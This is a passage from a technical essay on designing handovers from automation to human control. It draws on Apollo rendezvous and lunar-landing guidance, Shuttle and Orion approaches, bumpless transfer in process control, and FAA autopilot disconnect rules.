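Several of Apollo's reasons apply to other machines. One is that changes should be slow relative to whatever the person has to steer by. The lunar module circled the Moon at about 1.6 kilometres per second but closed on its target at walking or cycling speed for the last 3,000 feet. Similarly, a driver can take over fairly easily at 100 km/h behind a lorry doing 98. Changes can also be too slow, so Alexander and Becker recommend closing speeds high enough for the crew to notice what is happening and react.

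The person taking over should have few things to watch. In Apollo's final approach, the pilot mainly watched the distance, the closing speed and any drift of the target. The planners removed differences between the orbital planes beforehand so that the pilot did not have to correct them while braking. A driver similarly has few things to watch when the car has finished changing lanes and is centred in its lane.

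It helps if the person can see these things directly, and whether they can depends on the surroundings. In one exercise, Gemini IX-A approached its target from above. The planners had scheduled the burn for after sunset so that the target's flashing lights would show against the dark Earth. When a cover on the target failed to come off and seemed likely to hide the lights, they moved the burn to early morning, expecting the crew to see the target in reflected sunlight. The crew could not find it against the bright Earth until it was 3 nautical miles away. If the radar had failed, they could not have made the corrections before then.

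The rule for flying by hand also has to work without the equipment whose failure caused the takeover. Gemini's planners ensured this by choosing an angle over a radar reading. This is harder when the same thing affects both the machine and the person. A low sun that blinds a car's camera may also blind the driver, so the car should request the takeover earlier or wait until the road turns away from the sun.

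Finally, the handover state should leave room for error in every direction. Apollo's height difference of 15 nautical miles was almost exactly midway between values that were too small and values that were too large. A smaller difference would have saved propellant, but errors that reduced it further would then have taken the module out of the manageable range.

These criteria can conflict with one another and with other goals. In the planned takeover for the lunar landing, for example, the designers deliberately left the module moving.

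### Finding the limits in simulators

Engineers could work out by analysis how strong the thrusters had to be, but they needed trials with pilots to find out what people could manage. *Study of manual control of the Apollo LEM* describes an early NASA simulation used to find out whether a pilot could take over the lunar module between 15,000 and 10,000 feet above the surface and land satisfactorily, and what flight information the pilot would need.

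Hackler and colleagues describe a planned takeover much closer to the ground. Experience with aircraft suggested that 10,000 feet was about the greatest height from which a crew could usefully judge the landing area. In tests and simulations, pilots seemed unlikely to choose a new site while they were above about 5,000 feet. By 1968 the plan was for the pilot to take over at 500 feet, about 1,200 feet short of the landing site, while moving forward at 60 feet per second and descending at 15.

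At that point the crew could see well, had time to inspect the ground, and were high enough to abandon the landing safely. With the planned descent, an escape that took four seconds to start was no longer safe below about 200 feet. The forward speed let the module reach more alternative sites than it could from a hover, which mattered if the first site was covered in rocks. Hackler and colleagues note that these values could change as engineers learned more.

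The path that used the least fuel kept the landing site out of the crew's sight until the end of the approach. A path on which the module tilted at 10,000 feet so that the crew could see the site required 130 feet per second (2.3%) more total speed change, and therefore more fuel. Starting the visible part at 15,000 feet would have added about 25 seconds of viewing but required another 40 feet per second.

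The simulators were mostly fixed cockpits with working instruments, and later ones also showed the view outside. In one study of about 300 landings, the module's vertical speed at touchdown was between 4.9 and 6.9 feet per second 95% of the time, and its forward and sideways speeds were usually below about 1.5 feet per second. The landing gear could withstand a horizontal speed of up to 4 feet per second if the vertical speed was no more than 7. Most landings stayed within these limits after the analysts added the expected radar errors, though Hackler and colleagues warn that the results may be slightly optimistic.

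In four of these 300 landings (1.3%), the engine was still running when the module touched the ground, which could have damaged it. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The pilots were supposed to shut the engine down when a probe hanging 3 feet below the landing gear touched the surface. They reacted in about 0.3 seconds on average, but they were descending slightly too fast for that to always be quick enough. The engineers could ask pilots to descend more slowly, which would shrink the arrival range, or fit a 4-foot probe, which would give pilots about 0.6 seconds to react and so widen the manageable range.

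In helicopter tests, pilots had to stop all drift using the view out of the window, which took them about 15 seconds on average. At 200 feet, they took longer and were much less accurate. The helicopter gave a better view than the lunar module and flew over familiar ground, but it also flew in a crosswind, so the exact figures may not apply to the Moon. The loss of accuracy with height probably does, because drift is harder to see from further away.

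Other simulations tested takeovers during the rendezvous, at any point within 20 nautical miles of the target. Some starting paths would have missed the target by as much as 6 nautical miles. Some pilots had a working radar, while others had one update from the ground at 60,000 feet and then used a sighting mark, charts and a clock. Pilots completed the approach satisfactorily even with large starting errors and very little information. In the early runs, pilots who were closing too slowly corrected only the sideways drift. They had better control when they first sped up to the scheduled closing speed. Flying by hand typically required about 20 feet per second more velocity change than a comparable automatic approach.

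These studies show how far from the nominal state a pilot can start and still complete the task. They assumed that the module's attitude control was working, and they included too few runs to establish a success rate such as 999 in 1,000.

### What later missions changed

Apollo's planners relaxed the standard from Apollo 14 onwards. Leaving out the coelliptic orbit saved about two hours on a day that had grown to 23½ hours. The burn now took place at a fixed time and no longer pointed at the target, so the crew lost the simple manual rule for it. The final approach also became more sensitive to errors, and the planners accepted wider limits. They kept the 130 degrees of travel and the manual braking. They made the change because the ascents and rendezvous of Apollo 11 and 12 had gone almost perfectly, and because a crew in trouble could switch to the old method soon after reaching orbit.

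NASA first planned a similar approach for the Space Shuttle, with a burn at 27 degrees and 130 degrees of travel. Goodman's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations of the Space Shuttle* explains why it did not suit the new craft. Many of the Shuttle's targets would have no lights, and the burn was due after sunset, so the pilot could not just point at the target and fire. The Shuttle's thrusters were also much larger than Apollo's, and their exhaust could disturb a satellite's motion. In 1977 simulations, Apollo-style braking made one satellite tumble. The Shuttle might also run out of propellant for its forward thrusters during the approach.

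In April 1983 NASA adopted a different path, in which the Shuttle began its final approach about 8 nautical miles behind the target and at nearly the same height. When the pilot took over, the Shuttle was closing at only about 4 feet per second, compared with up to 40 in the earlier plan. The new approach used less propellant and let the crew wait safely if something went wrong, but in simulations with pilots its procedures were as complex as those of an improved version of the old approach.

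The planners still timed a correction late in the approach by the target's angle, as before, so that the manual phase would look much the same despite earlier errors. The pilot usually took over at about 2,000 feet, and the steps before that changed little from flight to flight. In 2000 the Shuttle's radar failed before a rendezvous with the International Space Station, and the crew completed the approach with a star tracker and, at close range, other sensors.

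Designers of the Orion spacecraft later returned to coelliptic orbits. In their 2010 plan, Orion would climb to the space station through two of them and time its last major burn by the angle to the station. Stuit gives two reasons in *Designing the STS-134 Re-Rendezvous*. The changing angle helps a star tracker estimate the craft's position before its other sensors are in range, although some navigation specialists doubt this is a real advantage. Timing the burn by angle also corrects small errors with almost no extra propellant, as it did on Apollo 11.

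Stuit's plan for testing Orion's sensors on one of the last Shuttle flights used a much smaller version of this approach. The Shuttle would fly 4,600 feet below the station, about a twentieth of Apollo's height difference, and drift towards it at less than 8 feet per second.

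## Making the automatic phase reach that state despite disturbances

The 15-nautical-mile height difference and the 27-degree angle helped Apollo's crews only if the lunar module could achieve both after an imperfect ascent. The engine might push slightly harder than expected, the computer might have a poor estimate of the craft's position, or lift-off might be late. The planners wanted a trajectory that was insensitive to such errors, so that they would hardly change the handover state. They worked through three main plans to get one.

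### Direct ascent

The first plan, direct ascent, was quick because the module was already on course when its engine shut down and would meet the other craft a third to two-thirds of a revolution later.

The planners wanted to be able to launch at any time within a 4-to-5-minute window. The target moved at about 1.6 kilometres per second, so it covered almost 500 kilometres in five minutes, and each lift-off time needed its own path. According to Alexander and Becker, the module travelled from about 120 to 300 degrees around the Moon before meeting the target. Some lift-off times could also lead to an orbit whose lowest point was unsafe.

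Small speed errors at engine shutdown quickly led to large position errors. In an orbit 60 nautical miles up, an extra 1 m/s, about 0.06% of orbital speed, puts a craft about 12 kilometres from its planned position half a revolution later. The crew could correct this on the way, but the times and places of the corrections would vary from one lift-off to the next.

### Adding burns to remove errors early

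The planners next considered sending the module into the same low orbit whatever its lift-off time. The crew would wait there until the target reached the right angle, then climb to meet it. This standardized the geometry but not the lighting, because the time of the climb still depended on the lift-off. The module would also start about 70 nautical miles below the target and close too fast for its small thrusters.

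A coelliptic orbit before the climb slowed the approach. The planners intended to fix the time of TPI by varying the high point of the module's first orbit according to the lift-off time. They then ran dispersion analyses to calculate how far errors in the ascent, navigation and burns would spread the later states. Analyses from late 1965 to mid-1966 showed that ascent errors could shift TPI by a large amount, and that the crew could not correct them before the final approach.

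The planners therefore added another burn. The module would now enter a standard orbit, and its computer would choose the size of the first burn so that the target reached the right angle at the planned time. This burn would change the height difference between the two craft, and so how fast the module caught up, since a lower craft catches up faster. A second burn, about half a revolution later, would make the orbit coelliptic.

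Correcting an error this early takes only a small change in velocity. Suppose the module is going to be 5 kilometres too far back at TPI. The crew can fix this by making the first burn 0.15 m/s weaker and changing the second by the same amount, according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations. The module then flies about 0.7 kilometres lower and makes up the distance over the next hour and a half. The height difference ends up 2.5% too large, which hardly matters to the pilot.

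More dispersion analyses in late 1968 showed a fault in the timing of the second burn, which was due when the module reached the first high or low point of its orbit after the first burn. In a nearly circular orbit, a small change in speed can move those points a long way around the Moon, which makes them a poor trigger. For some errors, the time between the burns shrank sharply, so the planners fixed the interval at half an orbit instead.

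The planners also eliminated one source of variation, the launch window, which was the reason the height difference had to range from 15 to 50 nautical miles. They decided that no realistic situation required a window of more than a few seconds. If the module missed its lift-off time, the crew could wait about two hours for the target to come round again. Without the window, the height difference would stay below about 25 nautical miles, even with predictable errors.

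The extra burns made the rendezvous longer. When NASA worked out the crew's procedures in detail through rehearsals, it found that 30 minutes between entering orbit and the first burn was too short. It lengthened the interval to about 50 minutes so that the crew could first align their instruments and track the target. Apollo 11 and 12 flew the resulting plan.

### Starting the final approach by angle

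Some errors remained after the two burns, but starting TPI by angle kept most of them from changing the approach. At the planned height difference of 27.8 kilometres, the module gains on the target at 36.7 m/s.

The target is 27 degrees above the horizontal when the module is 54.6 kilometres behind it. If the module is 5 kilometres farther behind than planned, a crew that waits for that angle starts the burn about 136 seconds late (5,000 m / 36.7 m/s ≈ 136 s).

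If the crew made the planned burn by the clock instead, the module would still be 5 kilometres behind the target at the planned time of the meeting. A working computer could calculate a new burn to arrive on time, but it would differ from the one the crew had practised:

| Module's position when the clock runs out | Target's angle | Burn needed | Direction of burn above horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
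| 5 km too far back | 25° | 7.3 m/s | 10° |
| As planned | 27° | 7.4 m/s | 24° |
| 5 km too far forward | 29° | 8.0 m/s | 38° |

The target's angle changes by only 2 degrees, but the direction of the burn changes by 14. A pilot without a computer who aimed the burn straight at the target would be off by about 15 degrees in the first case and 8 in the last.

Waiting for the angle makes an error in height easier to handle, though it does not correct the error. If the height difference is 20% too large, the module reaches the 27-degree point 65 kilometres behind the target instead of 55. It closes at 44 m/s and needs a burn of 8.9 m/s, but the angles and the 43-minute flight time stay the same. The planners expected the height difference and burn to vary by no more than 20 to 30%.

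A car can use the same principle by following at a fixed time gap. At 100 km/h, 60 metres is a gap of 2.2 seconds. If the lorry ahead slows to 80 km/h before the handover, the car can close to 48 metres without giving the driver any less time to react.

### The short rendezvous

Apollo 15's crew had proposed the shorter plan, which saved two hours, and had tried it in simulators. NASA adopted it from Apollo 14 onwards. The module lifted off at a precise time and entered an orbit that would bring it to the right place for TPI 38 to 45 minutes later. Two or three minutes after entering orbit, the crew could make a small "tweak" burn to correct errors in the ascent. If the errors were too large, they could switch to the coelliptic sequence at about five minutes.

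The first flight of this plan needed the tweak. According to NASA's *Postflight Evaluation of the Apollo 14 Spacecraft Trajectories* (1971), tracking just before lift-off showed that the module should leave about one second later than the crew had been told. Flight controllers had agreed not to make such late changes, so the crew kept to the original time. The module also entered orbit about 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) off its planned position along the track. Without a correction, the predicted angle at TPI was 27.9 degrees instead of 26.6. A tweak of 10 feet per second (3 m/s) brought the prediction to 26.5. The tweak was about as large as the planners' one-standard-deviation estimate, so its size was not unusual.

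Some of that tweak made up for an earlier correction. Right after the engine shut down, the crew had removed small leftover errors in velocity. But the module was still out of position, and restoring the planned velocity increased the required tweak from about 7 to 10 feet per second. Correcting one part of the state to its nominal value can move the craft further from the handover state if the other parts are still wrong.

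The short plan also left less time for corrections to work. The target moves 1.6 kilometres per second, so the two errors together came to about 4 kilometres. By the estimate above, the coelliptic sequence could have removed an error of that size with a velocity change of a few tenths of a metre per second.

It also left less time to find out where the module was. Tracking after the tweak changed the computer's TPI solution by about 10 feet per second, as much as the tweak itself, so the predicted angle of 26.5 degrees had come from a poor estimate. NASA had expected uncertainty of this size and concluded that the short rendezvous needed good navigation. Meanwhile, the other craft's computer, which was the backup, accepted a bad radio measurement that moved its estimate of the module's position by about 8 nautical miles, and its TPI solution was unusable for a while.

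The module's own computer had a good solution by the time of the burn. The two later corrections were only 2 and 1 feet per second, and the craft docked 1 hour 47 minutes after lift-off. This plan saved time, but it depended more on accurate ascents and tracking than the earlier plan did.

### Correcting errors continuously

The rendezvous plans correct errors at a few separate burns. The engine ran throughout the descent to the Moon, so the computer could correct the path every two seconds. In *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance*, Klumpp (1971) derives the equation the computer used.

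At each step, the computer finds a smooth curve from the module's current position and velocity to a target position, velocity and acceleration. The simplest curve that meets these five conditions is a fourth-degree polynomial in time. The acceleration needed to follow it is

A = 12(R_T − R)/T² + 6(V_T + V)/T + A_T

R and V are the current position and velocity, and R_T, V_T and A_T are the target values. T is the time relative to the target, so it is negative beforehand and zero at the target. The computer applies the equation separately in each of three directions.

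To see what happens to an error, compare a module on the ideal path with one that is a distance e away from it. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the target values and leaves

e″ = −12e/T² + 6e′/T

where e′ is the error in velocity and e″ the error in acceleration. Trying a solution of the form e = Tᵖ gives p² − 7p + 12 = 0, so p is 3 or 4 and the general solution is

e = aT³ + bT⁴

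The starting error sets a and b. Both terms go to zero at the target, as do the errors in velocity and acceleration. Suppose the module is 100 metres off with no velocity error 60 seconds before the target, and that the engine produces exactly the acceleration requested:

| Time to target (s) | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 31 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 1.5 |
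| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The correction initially requires an extra acceleration of only 0.33 m/s². But if the same 100-metre error appears 10 seconds before the target, the equation gives 12 m/s², more than seven times lunar gravity. The required acceleration grows without limit as T approaches zero.

The designers avoided this by ending each phase before its target. For the braking phase, which used most of the fuel, they set the target about 60 seconds after the end of the phase. This leaves a small error when the phase ends. For example, a 100-metre error two minutes before the end, or three minutes before the target, shrinks to 11 metres by the end.

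Feedback also requires an engine that can adjust its thrust. The descent engine could run near full power or between 11% and 65% of its rated thrust, but not in between. For most of the braking phase, the thrust calculated from the equation was more than the engine could produce, so the engine ran at maximum and could not make up for a shortfall. The designers arranged for the calculated thrust to drop into the adjustable range about two minutes before the phase ended, which gave the computer time to correct for differences in engine performance and errors in the terrain model. According to NASA, this drop came 12 seconds earlier than planned on Apollo 14, partly because the engine was slightly stronger than predicted.

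The method used propellant efficiently. The braking phase used more than 6,600 kilograms, and Klumpp cites an analysis that put this within 16 kilograms of the minimum for paths with the same two minutes of reduced thrust. The 16-kilogram figure therefore does not include the extra propellant needed for that margin.

Klumpp also derives a more general version that follows a reference trajectory, a planned path as a function of time. It commands the planned acceleration minus corrections for errors in position and velocity. Designers can choose how strong these corrections are, and the equation above corresponds to one such choice. In simulations the general version reduced errors significantly faster, but it came too late for Apollo 11, and the improvement was too small to justify rewriting the program for later flights.

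No version of the equation can correct an error in the target or in the computer's estimate of the module's position. On Apollo 14, the automatic guidance was steering the lunar module toward a point about 1,400 feet short of the intended site, apparently because of an error in the map data. The commander flew the rest of the way by hand and landed within 175 feet of the site. The module landed with 66 seconds of propellant left, less than the plan's low estimate. The automation probably brought the module very close to its target state, but the commander still needed a large part of the manageable range.

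### Letting the arrival time vary

If the commander chose a landing site further away, the computer recalculated the time T in Klumpp's equation, because keeping the old arrival time would have caused an unnecessarily violent correction. The crew waiting for 27 degrees similarly let the time of the burn change to keep the geometry.

Fogle (1992), in *Robust Rendezvous Maneuver Point Conditions*, uses the same freedom to choose where a rendezvous burn should take place. If the craft may arrive a little early or late, more than one burn will produce a meeting. For a small change δt in the arrival time, the required burn changes by

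δ(Δv) = w δt

where w is a vector that depends on the two orbits and on where the burn takes place. An error in the burn along w only changes the time of the meeting, but an error at right angles to w causes a miss. The best place for the burn is therefore one where the most likely error lies along w.

An error in the size of the burn lies along the burn, so the designer looks for a burn point where Δv and w are parallel. A small error in direction is perpendicular to the burn, so for that error Δv and w should be perpendicular. No burn point can satisfy both conditions. In a case much like Apollo's, with the chasing craft in a circular orbit 20 kilometres below its target, Fogle found points that tolerate errors in size and points that tolerate errors in timing, but none that fully tolerate errors in direction.

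Apollo's final approach had some of this tolerance. By the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, if the burn at TPI is 1 foot per second too strong and nobody corrects it, the module passes within about 750 metres of the target three minutes before the planned meeting time, and is about 2 kilometres away at the planned time. Most of the error changes when the module arrives, and the two later corrections can deal with the rest.

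The method also helps when a craft can measure angles but not distance. A target that is 10% further away and moving 10% faster follows almost the same path across the sky, so a star tracker's measurements are almost the same in both cases. If the computer overestimates the distance by 10%, it makes the burn about 10% too large but points it correctly. Fogle simulated an hour of such measurements in a long, narrow orbit around Mars. The resulting region of uncertainty lay along the line to the target and was between about 90 and 5,000 times longer than it was wide. When the burn took place at a suitable point, the paths of craft starting from different places in this region converged near the target, though the craft arrived at slightly different times. The paths converged less well in the case where the region was not yet so narrow.

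These results hold only for small errors. Fogle found some burn points that looked ideal in theory but would have shifted the arrival so much that the approximation failed. In a planned takeover, the new time must also suit the person and the surroundings. Apollo's burn, for example, could not be delayed much without putting the Sun in the crew's eyes.

### Predicting the arrival range

Designers need to know how large the remaining dispersion will be. One way is to describe the errors with a covariance matrix, a table that records the variance of each error and how strongly each pair of errors goes together. If P₀ is the matrix at the start, the matrix at a later time is

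P₁ = Φ P₀ Φᵀ + Q

where Φ shows how a small initial error grows and Q adds the effect of new disturbances on the way.

For example, suppose the lunar module enters its coelliptic orbit 38 minutes before TPI. Its height is uncertain by 0.5 kilometres and its position along the track by 1 kilometre, both as standard deviations. A module that is 1 kilometre too low gains about 3 extra kilometres in this time. The variance of its later position along the track is therefore

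1² + 3² × 0.5² + 2 × 3 × c

where c is the covariance of the two initial errors. If they are unrelated, c is zero and the standard deviation grows to 1.8 kilometres, or about 49 seconds in the time of the burn. If modules that are too low also tend to be too far forward, it can reach 2.5 kilometres. If they tend to be too far back, it can fall to 0.5. Separate limits on height and position would miss this difference.

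This calculation is fast, but it assumes that errors are small and their effects are proportional to their size, so it cannot easily represent an engine that has reached full thrust or a radar that drops out. In a Monte Carlo analysis, engineers simulate the whole automatic phase many times with randomly chosen errors and record where each run ends. Checking a limit of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 or so runs, which a computer can do far more easily than a group of pilots can. But the simulation includes only the errors that engineers put in, so it would not predict a bad radio measurement like Apollo 14's unless they had thought of that fault.

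NASA's programs for Apollo modelled the engines, accelerometers, radar, sextant and radio ranging, with drift, bias and noise in each. By Apollo 9, NASA had two working programs, one written by its own staff and one by a contractor, which modelled the errors differently. Comparing their results helped find mistakes. Alexander and Becker found covariance matrices especially useful for passing results from one phase of a mission to the next. They also recommend simple models where they are accurate enough.

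The work began badly because NASA first gave it to the developers of the onboard guidance, who knew little about the details of the rendezvous. It went better after the mission planners took over. Alexander and Becker recommend starting dispersion analysis as early as possible because late results force changes to the trajectory and the crew's procedures.

### Designing for a smaller spread

Apollo's planners changed the trajectory by hand each time an analysis revealed a problem. An optimisation program can do part of this automatically if its objective includes sensitivity as well as fuel:

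cost = fuel + λ × (variance of the handover state)

Desensitized optimal control penalises the amount by which an earlier error would change the final state. A larger penalty weight λ produces a path that uses more fuel but arrives more consistently. Covariance steering instead limits the final covariance matrix and chooses the planned path and feedback together to meet that limit with the least control effort.

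The limit on the standard deviation can be calculated from the range pilots can manage. If they can handle height differences within 7 nautical miles of the planned value, and 999 in 1,000 approaches must fall within that range, the standard deviation must be no more than 7 / 3.29 ≈ 2.1 nautical miles. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the planned value.

Reducing the spread below what the person needs can waste effort. Suppose disturbances add a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre at every step, and the controller then removes a fixed share of the total error:

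| Share of error removed at each step | Spread of the error (m) | Typical correction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Going from half to full correction reduces the spread by only 13% but makes the typical correction 73% larger. Noisy measurements reduce the benefit further because the controller also responds to the noise.

The reliability of an optimised path depends on the accuracy of its error model. If the real disturbances differ from the model, the path may include trade-offs that reduce sensitivity to the wrong ones. An untried method also has to be verified with a detailed simulation, so Alexander and Becker, drawing on their Apollo experience, advise teams with a tight schedule to use known "brute force" methods, even if these need much more computer time.

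## Passing control without a jump

A takeover can go wrong in the first second even if the machine arrives in exactly the planned handover state. The command sent to the machine may jump when one controller replaces another. The person may also misunderstand which functions they now control, leaving one unattended.

### Bumpless transfer

In the simplest example, from a process plant, an automatic controller is keeping a tank's level steady by holding its inlet valve 62% open. An operator can also set the valve by hand from a panel called a manual station, which was last left at 40%. If the operator switches to manual, the valve closes from 62% to 40% as fast as it can move, and the level falls.

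Engineers prevent this by making the station's setting track the automatic output while the controller runs the valve. The setting is then already at 62% when the operator switches over, so the valve does not move. This is called bumpless transfer, a change of controller that causes no jump in the command sent to the machine. If the station has a lever that cannot move by itself, the operator sets it to 62% before switching.

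The change back to automatic is harder because most controllers have a memory. A common type calculates the valve opening as

u = K e + I

where e is how far the level is below its target, K sets how strongly the controller responds and I is a running total of past errors. I is part of the controller's internal state, which is what it carries from one moment to the next.

Suppose I is 62 and the error is zero when the operator takes over. The operator closes the valve to 55%, and the level settles 3 points below its target. If I keeps growing by 1.2 points a minute, it reaches 74 after ten minutes. With K at 2, switching back to automatic then produces a command of 2 × 3 + 74 = 80%, a jump of 25 points. To avoid this, the controller can keep resetting I during manual control to the value that reproduces the operator's setting, which here is 55 − 6 = 49. Its first command is then 55%, and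 it opens the valve gradually from there. This works only because engineers know which number to reset and how to calculate it.

A smooth transfer can make a hidden leak like the one Bainbridge described even harder to notice. If the valve normally stands at 50%, the display should therefore show that 62% is unusual.

### The three phases of the lunar landing

Apollo's engineers had to solve the same problem between computer programs, and then between the computer and the commander. The lunar module descended in three phases, each with its own program. The planners accepted a less efficient path only in the last two, when the crew needed to see the landing site. According to Cheatham and Bennett's *Apollo Lunar Module Landing Strategy*, these two phases covered about 2% of the distance but took about 30% of the time.

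The table gives typical values from Klumpp, except the first and last speeds, which come from Ragsdale's *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (2019).

| Phase and program | Height at start | Distance to site | Speed at start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking (P63) | 15 km | 492 km | 1,700 m/s | 514 s |
| Approach (P64) | 2.2 km | 7.5 km | 129 m/s forward, 44 m/s down | 146 s |
| Final descent (P66) | 30 m | 11 m | 1 m/s down | 31 s |

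The heights varied between missions. *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (Eppler, 2019) puts the start of the approach at 5,000 to 8,000 feet (1.5 to 2.4 kilometres).

The braking program had to begin smoothly even if the module's orbit was slightly wrong. About ten minutes before ignition, the computer calculated when to start the engine and which way the module should point, so that the first guidance command would match the direction the module was already facing. The engine then ran at minimum thrust for 26 seconds while the autopilot lined up the thrust with the module's centre of mass. When the guidance program took control, it typically commanded a turn of only 2 milliradians, about a tenth of a degree.

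When the module changed from braking to approach, it had to pitch forward a long way so the crew could see the landing site. The computer limited the speed of such large turns and could spread them over several of its two-second cycles. Nobody was flying by hand at that point, and the crew expected the movement.

### Matching the approach to the final descent

Even a small jump would have mattered at the end of the approach, because the module was only 30 metres up. The final-descent program controlled speed but not position, so it could not steer the module back to the landing site. The approach program therefore had to end at a position, speed and acceleration from which the module would reach the right place just by stopping.

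Klumpp gives the rule for horizontal motion. Every two seconds the program commanded an acceleration of

a = −v/5 − 0.4 a₀

where v is the horizontal speed in metres per second and a₀ is the previous command. For the first command, a₀ was the last one from the approach program. The module slowed down by tilting backwards, so the tilt stayed the same only if the new command equalled the old one. Setting a₀ = a gives

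a = −v/7

A craft that always slows down at this rate travels about 7v metres before it stops. If the approach ends 11 metres short of the site, the matching speed is about 1.6 m/s and the matching deceleration is about 0.22 m/s², which requires a tilt of 8 degrees. The module then starts the final descent without pitching, and its speed and distance from the site reach zero together.

Suppose instead that the module arrives at the same point with the same tilt but at 3 m/s. The first command is then 0.51 m/s², so the tilt jumps from 8 to about 17 degrees. The module also stops about 8 metres beyond the site. These figures ignore the time the module takes to tilt, which would slightly increase the overshoot.

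For vertical speed, the program instead adopted the module's descent rate at the moment it started and held that rate until the commander changed it. This mattered because the commander could take over at any time during the approach. If the program had always aimed for 1 m/s, and the commander had taken over while descending at 5 m/s, the computer would have corrected the difference with a time constant of 1.5 seconds. That requires an upward acceleration of 2.7 m/s², so the thrust would have jumped to more than two and a half times what the module needed to hover. Adopting the existing rate is the same solution as making the manual station track the valve.

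### Sharing control between the commander and the computer

The Apollo 11 crew could choose from three programs for the final descent. P65 was fully automatic and P67 was fully manual. In P66 the commander controlled the lunar module's attitude, and so its horizontal motion, while the computer operated the throttle to hold the descent rate. Each click of a switch changed that rate by 1 foot (0.3 metres) per second.

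The two tasks interfere with each other when one person does both. To move sideways, the pilot tilts the module so that part of its thrust points sideways, then tilts it the other way to stop. At a tilt of 20 degrees, only 94% of the thrust points upwards. Unless someone opens the throttle, the module gains about 1 m/s of downward speed in ten seconds. In P66 the computer corrected for this automatically, and for the module getting lighter as it burned propellant, so the commander could concentrate on where to land.

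According to Ragsdale, NASA gave up on P67 before Apollo 11 because simulations showed it was too much work for the pilot. Commanders used P66 for all six landings, usually from about 500 feet. NASA eventually removed the other two programs from the computer to make room for changes.

When control is shared, it is more important for the person to know which functions are theirs. During the automatic approach, tilting the commander's hand controller moved the landing site in one-degree steps, as seen from the module. In attitude-hold mode, the same controller tilted the module. To start P66, the commander had to select attitude hold and then move the descent-rate switch, so a single accidental movement could not start it. The commander could not return to P65 afterwards.

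Apollo 12 showed that a commander might also need to hand one function back to the computer. Just before touchdown, the engine kicked up dust that hid much of the surface from the commander, and sideways drift is hard to judge against a moving sheet of dust. NASA then added an option to P66 in which the computer removed horizontal speed while the commander still controlled the descent rate. Klumpp's rule for horizontal motion describes this later version of P66.

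### Apollo 11's early takeover

On Apollo 11, the automatic guidance brought the module to a good handover state above the wrong place. When the module came round from behind the Moon before its descent, it was moving about 20 feet per second faster than planned. Ragsdale attributes this to the crew firing small thrusters to test the controls while the program that measured such changes in speed was not running. Others have blamed the Moon's uneven gravity, or air that escaped from the docking tunnel when the two craft separated, but he thinks these effects were too small.

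The braking and approach phases then went almost as planned, except that the module was heading about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) too far west. Apollo's specification required half of all landings to be within 3,000 feet of the target, and this error was about six times that distance. The module was approaching a 620-foot-wide crater surrounded by car-sized boulders, which the computer could not detect.

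NASA's record of the landing gives these times, counted here from the start of the approach program:

| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:21 | Commander tries attitude hold for 10 seconds, then returns to automatic |
| 0:46 to 1:26 | Three computer alarms |
| 1:37 | Commander moves the landing site by accident |
| 1:41 | Commander selects attitude hold |
| 1:50 | P66 starts |
| 2:56 | Low-propellant light comes on |
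| 4:08 | Landing |

The alarms meant the computer had more work than it could process. They did not affect the guidance, but they kept the commander, Neil Armstrong, from studying the ground until late in the approach. Until then he was unsure where the module would land, and at first it seemed to be heading for a point short of the crater.

Armstrong took over at 410 feet, with the module moving forward at 50 feet per second. The automatic sequence would have continued to about 100 feet, but his takeover was close to the one planners had designed for pilots, at 500 feet and 60 feet per second. He had also tried the manual controls a minute and a half before he needed them, so he already knew how the module responded.

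Armstrong flew over the crater, nearly levelling off at 300 feet and again at 80. The module landed about 1,100 feet beyond and 400 feet to one side of where the automatic system would have put it. It touched down while descending at about 2 feet per second and moving horizontally at about 3, well within what the landing gear could withstand. Ragsdale thinks the module would probably have crashed if Armstrong had left it in automatic.

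The landing took 52 to 62 seconds longer than an automatic one would have. The module landed with enough propellant for another 40 to 50 seconds, but the crew would have had to commit to landing or abort 20 seconds before the propellant ran out. Armstrong could manage the height, speed and attitude he was given, even over such bad ground, because he still had enough propellant to fly somewhere else. If he had taken over with a minute less propellant, the same height and speed would have been outside the manageable range.

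### Autopilots that hold a force

An aircraft is in trim when it flies steadily without anyone pushing on the controls. Suppose ice forms on the left wing and the aircraft starts to roll left. The autopilot turns the control wheel to the right to keep the wings level, and turns it further as the ice gets thicker, so the pilots see an aircraft flying level. Eventually the autopilot reaches the limit of the control it can apply and disconnects. The wheel returns towards its centre and the aircraft rolls. If it rolls at 10 degrees per second and the pilots need three seconds to respond, they take over at a bank of 30 degrees.

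As in the tank, the jump happens because the automatic command was far from the manual one at the moment of transfer. But the pilots get a worse handover state as well as a sudden movement. The US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) describes crews who suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim, close to stalling and much less aerodynamically efficient than usual.

The US rule on autopilots in large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329, limits the disturbance a change of control may cause. The version in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, current in June 2026, allows only a "minor transient" when pilots engage the autopilot or when it disconnects in normal conditions. A minor transient is easy for pilots to handle and does not significantly reduce safety margins. When the autopilot disconnects in rare conditions or after a failure, the rule allows a "significant transient", which may cause non-fatal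 injuries. Pilots must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

Like a manageable range, these limits depend on what a pilot can handle. The definitions contain no angle or rate of roll, so manufacturers and regulators have to judge each aircraft by analysis, simulation and flight tests. This lets the limit suit the aircraft, but the result also depends on how well the test pilots represent a tired crew at night.

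The rule also requires a light and a sound, distinct from every other cockpit warning, when the autopilot disconnects. Each pilot must have a disconnect button on the control wheel. The cockpit must display the current mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count as a display because, for example, a switch can stay "on" after the autopilot has disconnected by itself.

A warning at disconnection comes too late for pilots to prepare. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the advisory circular that explains how manufacturers can meet the rule, recommends an earlier alert, which it calls "bark before bite". If the autopilot has to keep holding the controls to one side, it should alert the pilots before it reaches its limit. They can then take hold of the controls, ready for the force, and disconnect the autopilot themselves. The circular's preferred design keeps the autopilot connected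 while the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot does disconnect automatically, the alert must come early enough for the pilots to act first.

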